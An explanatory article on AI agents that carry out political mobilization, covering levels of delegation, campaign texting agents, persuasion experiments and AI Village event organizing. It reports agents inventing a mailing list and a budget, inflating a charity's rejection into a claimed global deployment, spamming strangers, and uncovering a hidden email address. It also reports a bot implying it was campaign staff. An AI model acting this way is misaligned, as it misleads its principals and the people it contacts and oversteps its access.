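# AI agents that carry out political mobilization

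## What it means for an AI agent to mobilize people

Political mobilization means getting other people to take part in politics, for example by voting, writing to officials, volunteering or attending a protest. Parties, unions and neighbourhood groups have long done this by knocking on doors, phoning and mailing. Much of the work is sending messages, keeping track of who answered, and arranging times and places, and AI agents can now do a good part of it. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as email, a browser or a payment method to pursue a goal. *AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026) reports on a Harvard workshop of organizers, technologists and social scientists. It distinguishes agents, which take many steps with little human direction, from chatbots, which wait for the user's next message.

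An agent's principal is the person or organization it acts for. A recipient is someone the agent contacts who did not ask for its help. An agent that compares the prices of internet plans for its principal may have no recipients, but an agent that mobilizes people nearly always does, because its task is to get people other than the principal to act.

Political scientists have mostly defined mobilization broadly. According to Green and Schwam-Baird (2016), the standard work, Steven Rosenstone and John Mark Hansen's *Mobilization, Participation, and Democracy in America*, counts both campaign appeals, such as a party's phone call before an election, and informal conversations with friends and family that stir an interest in politics. Its chapter on the logic of participation opens with a passage from Jack Nagel, who held that ordinary people initiate little of what we call participation and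 that governments, parties, interest groups and organizers stimulate most of it. Some scholars reserve "mobilization" for the mass partisan drives of the period when American parties were strongest, and call modern appeals to finely targeted groups "activation". The broad meaning suits agents better because an agent can make a campaign's appeal and a neighbour's appeal with the same tools, and sometimes in the same message.

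Mobilization asks people to act, while persuasion changes their opinions. Someone who already dislikes a proposed rent rule but has never sat through a council meeting needs no argument about rents. It might help to give them the date, the room number and some reason to think that others will come. Partisan campaigns often prefer mobilization, since it can be cheaper to bring out a hundred supporters who stayed home last time than to convert fifty opponents. Many messages both persuade and mobilize.

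Administration keeps an organization or an election running without asking anyone to take part. *AI and the Future of American Politics*, an October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, reports that the Belgian union ACV-CVS has used AI to sort the hundreds of emails its members send each day. This is administration, but it would become mobilization if the software replied to ask members to join a picket. The same essay reports that about ten million Americans have used Resistbot, a chatbot that helps people draft and send messages to their elected leaders. A person who uses it to write to a senator is participating in politics but has not mobilized anyone else.

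### From a goal to a series of actions

Suppose a tenant has contact details for 300 neighbours and wants a full room at an upcoming city council hearing on a rent rule. She gives that goal to an agent.

The software that runs the agent passes the goal to the language model, along with a description of each tool and the inputs it takes. The model writes a plan: find the date, draft an invitation, send it, count the replies, and remind people the evening before. It then outputs a request, in a fixed format, to use one of the tools, such as a search of the council's website. Because the model produces only text, the software runs the search and adds the result to the text the model processes next. If the result is that the hearing starts at seven on a Thursday and speakers must register by noon the day before, the model can then put the deadline in the invitation. The cycle repeats with each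 email sent, each email that bounces and each question from a neighbour. It ends when the model's output marks the task as finished or when a limit on time or cost is reached, and it pauses whenever the software holds a request for the tenant's approval.

Approval therefore happens outside the model, between the request and its execution. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) describes how Anthropic built this step for Duet, its personal agent. When Duet requests an action that needs consent, the user receives a card showing the proposed action, its destination and its content, including the recipients. A separate automated check compares the action with the user's intent. Both are outside the model that performs the task, so nothing the agent reads can give the user's approval. This matters for an agent that handles replies from 300 people,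 since any reply could contain text meant to redirect it.

Mobilization breaks down into four tasks, and each calls for its own tools.

| Task | What the agent does | Tools it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mass outreach | Sends appeals to many people and answers their replies | A contact list; an email, text-message or phone account |
| Volunteer coordination | Recruits helpers, assigns shifts, fills gaps | A calendar, a sign-up form or spreadsheet, a messaging account |
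| Logistics | Books rooms and transport, files forms, orders supplies | A browser, stored logins, a payment method |
| Amplification | Posts, shares, likes or replies to make existing content more visible | One or more social media accounts |

Organizers are more willing to hand over some parts of this work than others. Participants in a workshop described by Chenoweth and colleagues broadly agreed that AI should do well-defined, labour-intensive jobs such as data cleaning, drafting and outreach logistics, and that people should remain responsible for strategy, judgment and values. They disagreed about how large a role AI tools might play in strategic work.

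### What consumer agents can do with email, accounts and money

By the end of October 2026, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered a personal agent with most of the tools in the table, though Anthropic's was still in a research preview with a waiting list. The companies promote these products for household errands and office work, but little in the tools limits them to those uses.

Meta released its agent, Muse, on September 8. Tom's Guide's *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online* reports that Muse can open a browser, fill out forms, send emails and make purchases, and that it keeps working after the user closes the app. It pays with a single-use card number, so it never handles the user's own card. Muse can also organize events, according to Mint's *Meta launches Muse AI agent*. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* reports that Muse asks for approval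 before it sends an email or completes a purchase but finishes some "low-risk" tasks without it. Muse also connects to Instagram and Facebook, although Engadget's example, sorting saved recipe videos, involves reading and not posting.

OpenAI's agents, called dots, followed on September 29. Each has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. OpenAI extended dots to its $20-a-month subscribers in December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes one everyday use in which a dot spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event the user is organizing and helps rearrange the shifts. This is volunteer coordination, whether or not the event is political. Users can set Custom Rules for which actions a dot may take alone, which need approval and which it may not take, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots* explains.

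Help Net Security reports that Duet needs separate approval for every payment and every new account, and that it may not trade securities, move money between bank accounts or enter someone else's account even if the user consents. The rule for messages is looser, as Duet asks only about those that are potentially sensitive.

Such limits work only to the extent that the agent follows them. OpenAI tested the model behind dots in simulated workplaces, using the default confirmation policy. The company classed 3% of the outcomes as misaligned, compared with 8% for an earlier model. Tom's Guide points out that these tests are deliberately difficult and do not predict how often things go wrong in everyday use.

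### Six levels of delegation

How much an agent does alone is separate from which tools it has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats it as a choice developers make regardless of the agent's capability. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces autonomy scales back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea machines remotely. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, which are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

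Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels by giving one agent, with the same model and tools, the same request at each level, which is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. When the user is an operator, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search queries and summarizes reports on demand. When the user is an observer, the agent delivers a finished report, and the user can only watch the activity log or press an emergency off-switch.

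Only the person who requested that report sees it, whereas a message to a neighbour reaches somebody else and usually cannot be taken back. A scale for mobilization therefore has to grade how much the principal has seen and agreed to by the time a message or booking goes out. It has six levels: advising, drafting, acting with per-message approval, acting after approval of a whole batch, acting under a standing instruction, and acting on the agent's own initiative. The first two are advice, meaning information, plans or drafts that have no outside effect until a person acts on them. The other four are delegated action, in which the agent itself acts for its principal, with outside effects.

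At the advising level, the tenant asks the agent how to fill the room. The agent may look up the date and the rules for speakers, suggest that she first recruit one person on each floor, and propose a reminder the evening before. She writes and sends everything herself.

At the drafting level, the agent writes 300 invitations with each neighbour's name and building, a sign-up form for speakers, a post for the building's online group and an enquiry to a community hall where people could meet beforehand. The drafts stay in a folder until the tenant sends, changes or discards them. Muse's permissions can limit an agent to drafting, since a user may give it access to an inbox without letting it send messages.

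With per-message approval, the tenant confirms each message or booking before the agent acts. The invitations alone need 300 confirmations, which take her 50 minutes at ten seconds each. If 60 neighbours write back with questions, the answers need 60 more confirmations. In a statement quoted by Help Net Security, Anthropic calls approval fatigue "a serious issue" because people who get too many requests learn to tap through them. Feng and colleagues list the same difficulty among the open questions for agents whose users act as approvers.

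Instead of confirming each of the 300 messages, the tenant can look over the list of neighbours, the text and the sending time, and approve the whole batch at once. If the messages all follow one template, she has read essentially everything her neighbours will receive, but if the agent wrote 300 different messages, she may have read only five. Her approval doesn't cover answers to the neighbours' replies, so those need a new approval or a different arrangement.

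A standing instruction is a general order that the agent keeps acting on without asking again. The tenant might tell it to get as many neighbours as possible to the hearing and to keep going until Thursday. The agent sends the invitations, answers questions, writes again to people who have not replied, moves a volunteer from one door to another and reserves the community hall. The tenant can read afterwards what it did. Current products can support this kind of instruction. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* reports that ChatGPT's scheduled tasks can recur at set times or respond to events in Gmail, and that a dot can run such checks across the apps its user has connected. An instruction can also contain an exception. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Plus now includes Dots* gives a sample order for a two-week apartment search that ends "Ask me before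 contacting anyone." If the tenant added that sentence, her agent would still count replies and check the council's agenda on its own, but it would again need her consent for each message.

At the last level, nobody tells the agent to fill the hearing. The tenant has given it access to her email and calendar for other purposes. It comes across the council's notice, connects it with her complaints about the rent, and writes to the 300 neighbours on its own initiative. Feng and colleagues' top level does not go this far, because their observer still made the original request. Dots do not go this far either. They look for useful work unprompted, but in that mode they can only read connected sources and save private notes. They cannot message other people, and Search Engine Journal notes that a user's Custom Rules cannot lift the restriction. A dot can, however, notice something and propose a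 step. One early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. In the tenant's case, a dot could find the notice, draft the invitations and ask whether to send them, which would be per-message or batch approval initiated by the agent.

Each action has its own level, so one campaign can run at several levels at once. The tenant could approve the invitations as a batch, let the agent answer routine questions under a standing instruction, and confirm the deposit for the hall herself. Duet would require her to confirm the deposit, because each payment needs a fresh approval and its background routines follow the same rules as everything else it does.

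## AI agents that contact voters

Unlike the tenant in the earlier example, who writes to neighbours, some of whom know her, a campaign that uses a texting agent writes to hundreds of thousands of strangers. A growing number of American campaigns used such agents before the November 2026 midterms, though nobody has a reliable count. Vendors admit that their clients dislike publicity, according to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI*. Higher Ground Labs (2026), which invests in technology for Democratic campaigns, describes most campaign use of AI that year as behind-the-scenes operational work.

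### The phone calls of 2023 and 2024

Campaigns first tried such agents on the phone. Civox, a London company, built a voice agent called Ashley, which phoned voters for Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania. Swenson's *Congressional candidate’s voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment* describes a test in which Ashley answered questions about Daniels's positions accurately but gave false information once the conversation went off topic.

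Peter Dixon, who ran for a House seat in Silicon Valley, was another client. His campaign filled in a long questionnaire about him, and Civox fed the answers to a language model. In The San Francisco Standard's *This Silicon Valley candidate is using freakishly smart AI bots*, a reporter talked with the agent for ten minutes and tried to trip it up. The reporter asked about Dixon's late nights playing soccer, an invented hobby, and the agent accepted the premise, replying that there was no record of soccer affecting his responsibilities.

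AI callers appealed to campaigns because of their price. Civox's chief executive, Ilya Mouzykantskii, said a human caller cost $1.25 to $1.50 per dial and an AI robocall 5 to 15 cents, and that Civox could charge much closer to the lower figure. Neither the company nor Dixon's campaign would release results. But Matthew Diemer, a Democrat running in Ohio, says in DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t* that Civox made almost 1,000 calls for him in five minutes and that nearly everyone hung up within seconds of hearing a voice that called itself an AI volunteer.

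Jim Ross, a San Francisco consultant, told the Standard that Civox hadn't solved the real problem of getting people to pick up the phone. Dixon's campaign partly worked around this by texting people and letting them opt in to a conversation. The agents that spread in 2026 don't call people at all.

### How a texting agent works

Convos, one of the vendors, first has each campaign load its website, speeches, press releases and anything else the agent should know into a knowledge base. The company's co-founder Tom Carroll says in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that the agent will discuss nothing else. Urban Milwaukee's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that Carroll has also contrasted Convos with ChatGPT and Gemini, saying it relies only on the client's data. According to CBS News, the agents run on the same kind of language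 model as those chatbots, so although the facts come from the campaign's documents, a model still writes every answer and can get the documents wrong.

Vendors also shape how the agent talks. Vector Political, a Democratic firm that sometimes uses Convos's software, instructs its agents to use deep canvassing. In this technique, the canvasser listens at length and with sympathy, then connects the voter's experiences to the campaign's cause.

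A human almost always writes and sends the opening text, and the AI takes over when somebody answers, Republican strategist Eric Wilson told KERA News. On the scale of delegation set out earlier, the campaign approves the opening message as a batch and leaves the replies to a standing instruction. Convos advises clients to keep the opener to a sentence, an introduction and a question. It encourages them to disclose that an AI agent is behind the message, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, but most states do not require this. In Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court race, voters heard from "a virtual assistant". A Convos demonstration bot that CBS News tried, set up to represent Donald Trump's 2024 campaign, instead introduced itself as "an Agent from the Trump 2024 team", which many people would take as a member of staff. It described itself as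 a digital assistant only when the reporter asked.

If the voter writes back, the agent drafts an answer. Carroll promises a response within 30 seconds in any language, which leaves no time for a staff member to read it first. Vector has a second bot check each draft for incorrect information before it goes out, which causes some of the delay that voters notice. Convos says its agent honours opt-outs and can tell from context when a person wants the texts to stop.

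During the conversation, Convos rates the voter from 0 to 100. Zero means that the person despises the candidate, and 100 means that the person fully supports the candidate and is motivated to work for the campaign. The campaign receives the score and can use it to decide whom to pursue and whom to drop. It can also receive the conversation itself. Ace Parsi, a Democrat who challenged Republican Representative Riley Moore in West Virginia in 2026, got every individual chat from his agent, along with summaries and scores, according to his campaign manager. Unusually, Parsi used the scores to phone voters the system had ranked as strongly opposed to him.

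### How many people answer

All the available figures come from vendors, their clients or the campaigns, and no outside party has audited them. Convos's largest documented programme was in Wisconsin, where a group called Defend Our Courts hired it to text voters identified as undecided, in support of the liberal candidate Chris Taylor. Taylor's campaign did not run the programme and said it could not control outside groups. The ratio of conversations to texts is similar everywhere.

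| Programme | Texts sent | Conversations | Conversations per 100 texts | Who supplied the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector Political, as told to CBS News | Over 3 million | Over 35,000 | About 1.2 | Vendor |
| Vector Political, as told to KERA News | 2.5 million | 20,000 to 30,000 | 0.8 to 1.2 | Vendor |
| Convos in Wisconsin | Over 1.1 million recipients | Over 10,000 replied | About 0.9 | Vendor's client |
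| Parsi campaign | 23,000 | About 400 | About 1.7 | Campaign |

The Wisconsin conversations took place in less than three weeks, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. Taylor won by a wide margin, but nobody compared voters who received the texts with similar voters who did not, so the result is not evidence that the texts helped.

Vendors' reply rates look much higher than 1%. KERA News reports that 5 to 10% of people reply, but Vector's totals in the same article work out to about one conversation per 100 texts. Both figures can be true because one counts people and the other counts texts. If each person received five texts over the year, Vector's 2.5 million texts would have gone to 500,000 people, and its 25,000 conversations would amount to 5% of them. Replies are also easier to get than conversations, because "wrong number" and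 "stop" count as replies. Repeated texting does not explain the Wisconsin figure, because Defend Our Courts counted people rather than texts and still had a response rate below 1%.

The length of the conversations is equally unclear. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, told CBS News that 10 to 20% of those who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. KERA News gives the same range for people who exchange ten or more texts. These measures may not match, since ten texts might take five minutes, or an afternoon if the voter is at work.

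### What the conversations do to opinions

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in December 2025, reports the best-known experiments on election chatbots. About 6,500 people took part in four of the experiments. Three were about elections, in the United States in 2024 and in Canada and Poland in 2025, and the fourth was about a ballot measure. Participants stated their preferences, exchanged three to five rounds of messages with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, and then stated their preferences again.

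The American experiment had 2,306 participants, who knew they were talking to an AI and did so for a median of about six minutes. In conversations about policy, chatbots arguing for Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Chatbots arguing for Trump moved Harris supporters 2.3 points towards him. Both shifts are larger than political advertisements usually produce. About one in 21 participants who talked to the Harris bot and one in 35 who talked to the Trump bot also changed how they said they would vote, according to Futurism's *Based Voters*.

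In the same month, *Science* published *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, by Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues. They tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with about 77,000 participants and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Training a model for persuasion made it up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting added up to 27%. Both methods worked by getting the model to give more information in the conversation, and where they increased persuasiveness, they also reduced accuracy.

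A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), compared AI models with 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who were paid £140 an hour. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career. The AI models shifted participants' policy views 5.9 points further than the canvassers did, but the canvassers had to type, which is not how they usually work.

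In the same study, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while champion debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had completed two coaching sessions. Campaign texting agents reply quickly, but their vendors want them to be brief, so they may lack much of the advantage measured in long chats.

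### From opinions to actions

These shifts in opinion are not evidence of turnout. A Trump supporter who moves from 10 to 14 on the scale will probably vote as before, and one who now prefers Harris may stay at home. The participants had also agreed to talk with a chatbot for a study, whereas about 99 in 100 people texted by a campaign do not start a conversation. If all 10,000 people who answered in Wisconsin had been as easy to persuade as those who talked to the Harris bot, fewer than 500 of the more than one million people contacted would have changed their stated vote.

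The effect on opinions also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues re-surveyed participants from their canvasser and debater experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) treats getting people's attention as a separate step that comes before persuading them. In one experiment, 5,198 people either discussed immigration policy with a chatbot or were exposed to traditional persuasion. The chatbot conversations were short, and participants typed a median of 98.5 words. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy*, reports that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for equally persuasive traditional methods, but that the traditional methods currently scale better.

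Two sets of experiments have gone beyond opinions and measured what people did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports on experiments with 14,779 paid participants in the United Kingdom. Each participant chatted by text with a model such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6, for about seven minutes on average. In most conversations, the model had instructions to get the participant to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or voting reform, without revealing that aim. A control group chatted about something neutral, such as recycling. Anyone willing to sign could then go to a separate website. The researchers counted a signature only if the person entered a name and email address, agreed to receive the organization's emails and clicked the final button.

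In the first experiment, in September 2025, the persuasive conversation increased petition signing by 12.8 percentage points. Participants also gave the sponsoring organization 8 pence more from their study bonus, and they were 11.3 points more likely to leave money with it when offered the chance to move it to another charity. They put slightly more effort into a tedious clicking task that raised money for the cause, but that result disappeared when the researchers excluded a petition on child poverty. In the second experiment, in March 2026, the conversation increased signing by 19.7 points and the share of participants who directed a small donation to the sponsor by 6.1 points.

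The second experiment also compared eight ways of asking, and all had a sizable effect on signatures. Giving people facts about the issue changed their opinions the most but did the least to get signatures, adding 16.2 points. Helping them plan when, where and how to act added 21.2 points. A prompt that let the model choose among all the techniques worked best, adding 23.7 points.

Across models and prompts, success at changing opinions did not predict success at getting signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across 8 in the second. Those are too few conditions to rule out a moderate relationship, though they were enough for the researchers to find a strong one between how much people felt they had learned and how far their opinions moved. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures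 came mostly from people who already supported it.

This difference between persuasion and mobilization makes the 0-to-100 score more useful than it first appears. A campaign that wants volunteers can ask the agent to find people near the top of the scale, who are the most likely to act when asked. No published experiment has tested whether this helps campaigns.

In the other behavioural experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After a text conversation of about ten minutes, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI persuaded more people to give and got larger gifts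 from those who did. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation decision.

Signing a petition during a paid survey takes a minute, and the £1 was money the participants had just received. Voting can require finding a polling place and queuing days or weeks after the conversation. The closest results for voting measure intentions and knowledge, not turnout. In an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, people who used an AI voter guide reported a stronger intention to vote, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*. In three experiments with nearly 2,900 people, Macdonald (2026) found large gains in knowledge among young voters without a party who used a voting-advice chatbot. Both tools informed people who had agreed to use them, which is very different from a campaign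 texting strangers.

No published experiment appears to have measured turnout after contact by an AI agent. Such an experiment would randomly assign registered voters to be contacted by the agent or by nobody, then check official records to see who voted. It would have to count everyone assigned to the agent, including the great majority who never replied. If one person in a hundred has a conversation and each conversation raises the chance of voting by ten percentage points, the programme produces one extra voter per thousand people texted, plus any effect of the opening text itself.

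The opening text an AI agent sends probably raises turnout a little. *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (Northeastern Global News, 2026) describes a national field experiment in which ordinary campaign texts slightly increased turnout in the 2018 midterms. Earlier research had generally favoured knocking on doors over less personal methods such as mail and phone calls. An AI agent adds conversation to a cheap channel, but no one has tested whether this makes texting closer to door-knocking in effectiveness.

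### Reach, privacy and accuracy

Supporters of texting agents argue that they reach people canvassers miss. Jessica Alter, co-founder of the Democratic-aligned group Tech for Campaigns, told CBS News that if some voters would rather talk to a chatbot than to an organizer at the door, campaigns should listen to them. The argument is plausible, since people have grown wary of opening the door to strangers and an agent can answer at midnight or in Tagalog. Andrew Missey, Convos's other founder, says some people write more when they know they are talking to an AI, though he calls the evidence anecdotal. No vendor has published data on whether the people who reply to agents are the same ones who ignore canvassers, which would be needed to test the supporters' claim. Alter also has doubts about texting, and told KERA News that AI is not best used to "rescue channels that people already hate".

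Santalucia's best example of reach also illustrates the privacy problem most clearly. One of Vector's agents told a woman at the start that it was a digital assistant. After 30 to 45 minutes she began describing how she had come to terms with her parents' racism, and she later wrote that she had never shared this with anyone. Santalucia watched the exchange as it happened. The woman knew she was talking to software, which may have made her more candid, but that did not mean she knew a political consultant could read along. A canvasser might hear the same story but would be unlikely to write all of it down. With an agent, the campaign gets a transcript of her exact words and, if it uses Convos's software, a score as well.

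Parsi's campaign told voters at the start of each conversation that they were texting with a chatbot, and he personally called everyone who expressed concern about the tool. A candidate can call them all when there are 400 conversations, but it would be impossible with Vector's 35,000.

Limiting an agent to a knowledge base of the candidate's own material gives it fewer chances to invent things but does not make it reliable. Nathan Rifkin, co-chief executive of Scale to Win, which provides organizing technology to progressives, warns that people can lead chatbots into saying "some pretty horrific things", possibly in the candidate's voice. His company competes for the same clients, which may bias him, but Ashley's off-topic errors in the Associated Press test are a milder case of the same weakness. The approved material also comes from the campaign, so if a press release is misleading, a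 second model that checks answers against it will pass misleading answers.

Voters have trouble catching such errors. In experiments with canvassers and debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had made things up. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

Labeling a chatbot as AI also doesn't seem to make people more guarded. The American participants in the *Nature* experiment knew they were talking to an AI and still shifted their views. Warnings have worked better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes two US studies, with about 3,200 participants in total, in which people warned before talking to a persuasive chatbot shifted about 46% less than people who were not. The Wisconsin opening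 message disclosed the virtual assistant and offered to answer questions about Taylor's record, but it contained no warning that the assistant's purpose was to win votes for her.

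## AI agents that coordinate volunteers and arrange events

Once the tenant's neighbours start to answer, she has to coordinate volunteers and arrange events. If twelve neighbours offer to help, somebody has to match them to floors and evenings, answer their questions, remind them, and find a replacement when one falls ill. Booking the community hall requires an enquiry, a date and a deposit. A rally in a park might also need a permit, and a few neighbours will need a lift to the council. If the council moves the hearing to another room, somebody has to tell everyone who was given the old location.

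An agent can attempt each of these jobs, but the jobs depend on one another and on real-world facts. Speakers must register by noon on Wednesday, so a reminder sent that evening is useless to them. A wrong address in a volunteer schedule misdirects the whole group, whereas a wrong answer from a campaign texting agent misinforms one voter.

### What movements have handed over

Organizers describe modest uses of AI. *Power, Not Panic*, by Anderson and Oso, cites a grassroots group that received more emails than it could handle during a national mobilization, from people asking how to get involved. AI-generated replies directed them to local actions. At FairCount in Mississippi, organizers used AI to analyze voice memos from canvassers, and a coalition in New Mexico used a closed GPT model to keep its partners' messages consistent. Only the email replies come close to volunteer coordination,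 and no agent assigned a shift or booked a room in any of these cases. The essay doesn't report how many people went to an action after getting a reply. Anderson and Oso both work for organizations that train organizers in technology, so they have a reason to choose encouraging examples.

*How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, 2025) summarizes a December 2024 Harvard workshop and describes civil society groups as slow to adopt AI. Most of its ideas about logistics are proposals, such as using AI to plan a protest's timing and escape routes. OpenAI's example of a dot that rearranges volunteers' shifts is a vendor's description of its own product and is not evidence of how movements have used it.

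The most detailed public records of agents doing this work come from outside politics.

### The gathering in Dolores Park

The AI Village is a public project in which AI models from several companies pursue open-ended goals. The nonprofit Sage runs it and documents it on its site, AI Digest. Each agent has a computer, internet access, an email account and a group chat with the others. In spring 2025, four agents chose the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person. On June 18, 23 people came to the event in Dolores Park, San Francisco.

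According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the agents wrote the story, made the slides, website and sign-up form, publicized the event on Twitter, recruited a host and sent out a feedback survey, but they failed to find a venue. OpenAI's o3, which led the search, invented a budget and emailed one venue in 26 days. Two Claude models together sent seven more emails, and one of the models began negotiating before it learned that the room cost $7,500. When a library in Oakland did not reply, o3 insisted that it would handle the phone calls, although none of the agents could make one. The organizers eventually told the agents to stop looking and pick a park.

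o3 also invented a mailing list of 93 people. It told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contents, even though several people told them that the list had never existed. One attempt to rebuild it produced the agents' own addresses and the project's help desk. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, estimates that the search wasted more than eight hours of every agent's time.

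People did most of the physical work. The organizers supplied someone to livestream the event, and Larissa Schiavo, who worked with a research group on AI welfare, answered a tweet and agreed to host. Schiavo recalls in *PRIMARY HOPE* that she emailed three times for the guide and more information, not realizing that the agents were offline. The slides arrived 52 minutes before the start, with a QR code that did not work. She brought her own satellite internet connection, read the story aloud, and counted the audience's votes on the plot. When one choice led to a passage that made no sense, she asked the agents to fix it. The agents also tried to order her a pizza but had no credit card, and a running group nearby happened to offer its leftovers.

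Schiavo knew most of the people who came, including her fiancé and one of her bosses. The event was also about AI, in a city where many people work on it. It is good evidence that agents could organize a small gathering with willing helpers, but it does little to show that they could fill a council hearing with strangers.

The Village's agents have since become better organizers. Tekofsky reports that models from late 2025 made things up less and stayed on task longer. For a second event in San Francisco, on June 13, 2026, an agent corrected an error in the venue's street address before it reached every flyer. Schiavo again did what the agents could not, which included signing the rental agreement, shopping, printing, and testing the equipment. But AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026), a summary that was written by a Claude model and may contain errors, reports that only 15 people attended,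 out of more than 70 who had said they would. If the tenant's neighbours turned up at the same rate, about 13 of every 60 who promised to attend the hearing would come.

The same event lost one of its agents at midnight, after Anthropic suspended all access to Claude Fable 5 because of a US export control directive. The other agents filled in. A tenant with a single agent would have no such backup, so she would need a copy of the volunteer schedule that she could use without the agent.

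### Hundreds of unwanted emails

Recruiting partners and helpers usually means sending unsolicited messages. In autumn 2025, four Claude models in the Village tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks, to promote a benefits eligibility checker and a daily puzzle. Tekofsky found in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that most of the emails contained false statements. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

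One charity, Heifer International, answered, and two of its staff separately declined the tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" it. The agents exaggerated this claim in successive emails until Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally, even though Opus's own notes recorded the rejection throughout. Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the agents' reasoning and avoids calling the claims lies. The tenant's agent could similarly claim the endorsement of a legal aid office that had written back only to say it was too busy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same goals, sent seven emails, all of them truthful.

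In December the organizers asked the agents to do random acts of kindness and confirm that each one was appreciated. The agents sent hundreds of thank-you emails to developers and educators, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), another model-written summary. Guido van Rossum, who created the Python language, wrote "Stop," and programmer Dan Abramov replied that spamming people was not a kindness. The agents checked carefully that each email had gone out, but the summary mentions only one confirmed positive response, from a chair-caning business.

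Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go language, publicly posted a furious response to the email. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, traced the email and found that Claude Opus 4.5 had obtained Pike's email address by adding a suffix to the URL of a code change, which reveals email addresses that people have hidden from their profiles.

Willison objects that the organizers let software take up strangers' time with no human review. He considers mistakes in the emails beside the point, since agents will obviously make some. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the Village, replied that agents need email for anyone to learn how well they do real tasks such as organizing events, and that these emails had probably wasted very little time. He conceded that the team should have acted sooner, when the agents began writing to charities. The team then told the agents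 to send no unsolicited email. Willison points out that the team had to give some instruction of this kind, because an agent with a browser can open a new email account if it loses the old one.

The tenant cannot adopt the Village's rule, since her invitations are unsolicited. But she can choose the recipients herself and forbid the agent to look up anyone else. She also has more to lose than the Village did, because she will keep seeing her neighbours, while Pike will probably never deal with those agents again.

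### Wrong addresses, false confirmations and unapproved orders

In February 2026, the Village's agents had a week to adopt a park and get it cleaned. This is the closest they have come to coordinating volunteers. They chose Devoe Park in the Bronx and Mission Dolores Park in San Francisco after studying litter complaints. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, also a model-written summary, reports 13 sign-ups, ten of them for the Bronx. It covers the five days ending on the Friday before the cleanup, so it gives no attendance figure.

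Two days before the cleanup, an agent noticed that all the Devoe Park documents gave the address of a different park, three miles away. The agents corrected dozens of files and, for at least the second time, fixed a calendar file that showed the wrong date. Email filters quarantined many of their confirmation messages, so some volunteers may have heard nothing. San Francisco's parks department wanted three to four weeks' notice, and the agents postponed the cleanup there.

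A human organizer can also copy down an address wrongly, but an agent can spread the mistake through every document within minutes and then rely on those documents to answer the next question. False confirmations can arise in a similar way. Tekofsky suggests that o3 filled gaps with plausible placeholders, and that the note marking them as placeholders was lost when the system compressed its memory. If an agent writes "hall: Tuesday, 6 pm" in a plan before anyone at the hall has replied, a later summary may record a booking. Asking the agent whether the hall is booked will not expose the error, because the agent will consult the same summary. The tenant needs to see the hall's email or booking reference, and to check the hearing room on the council's website.

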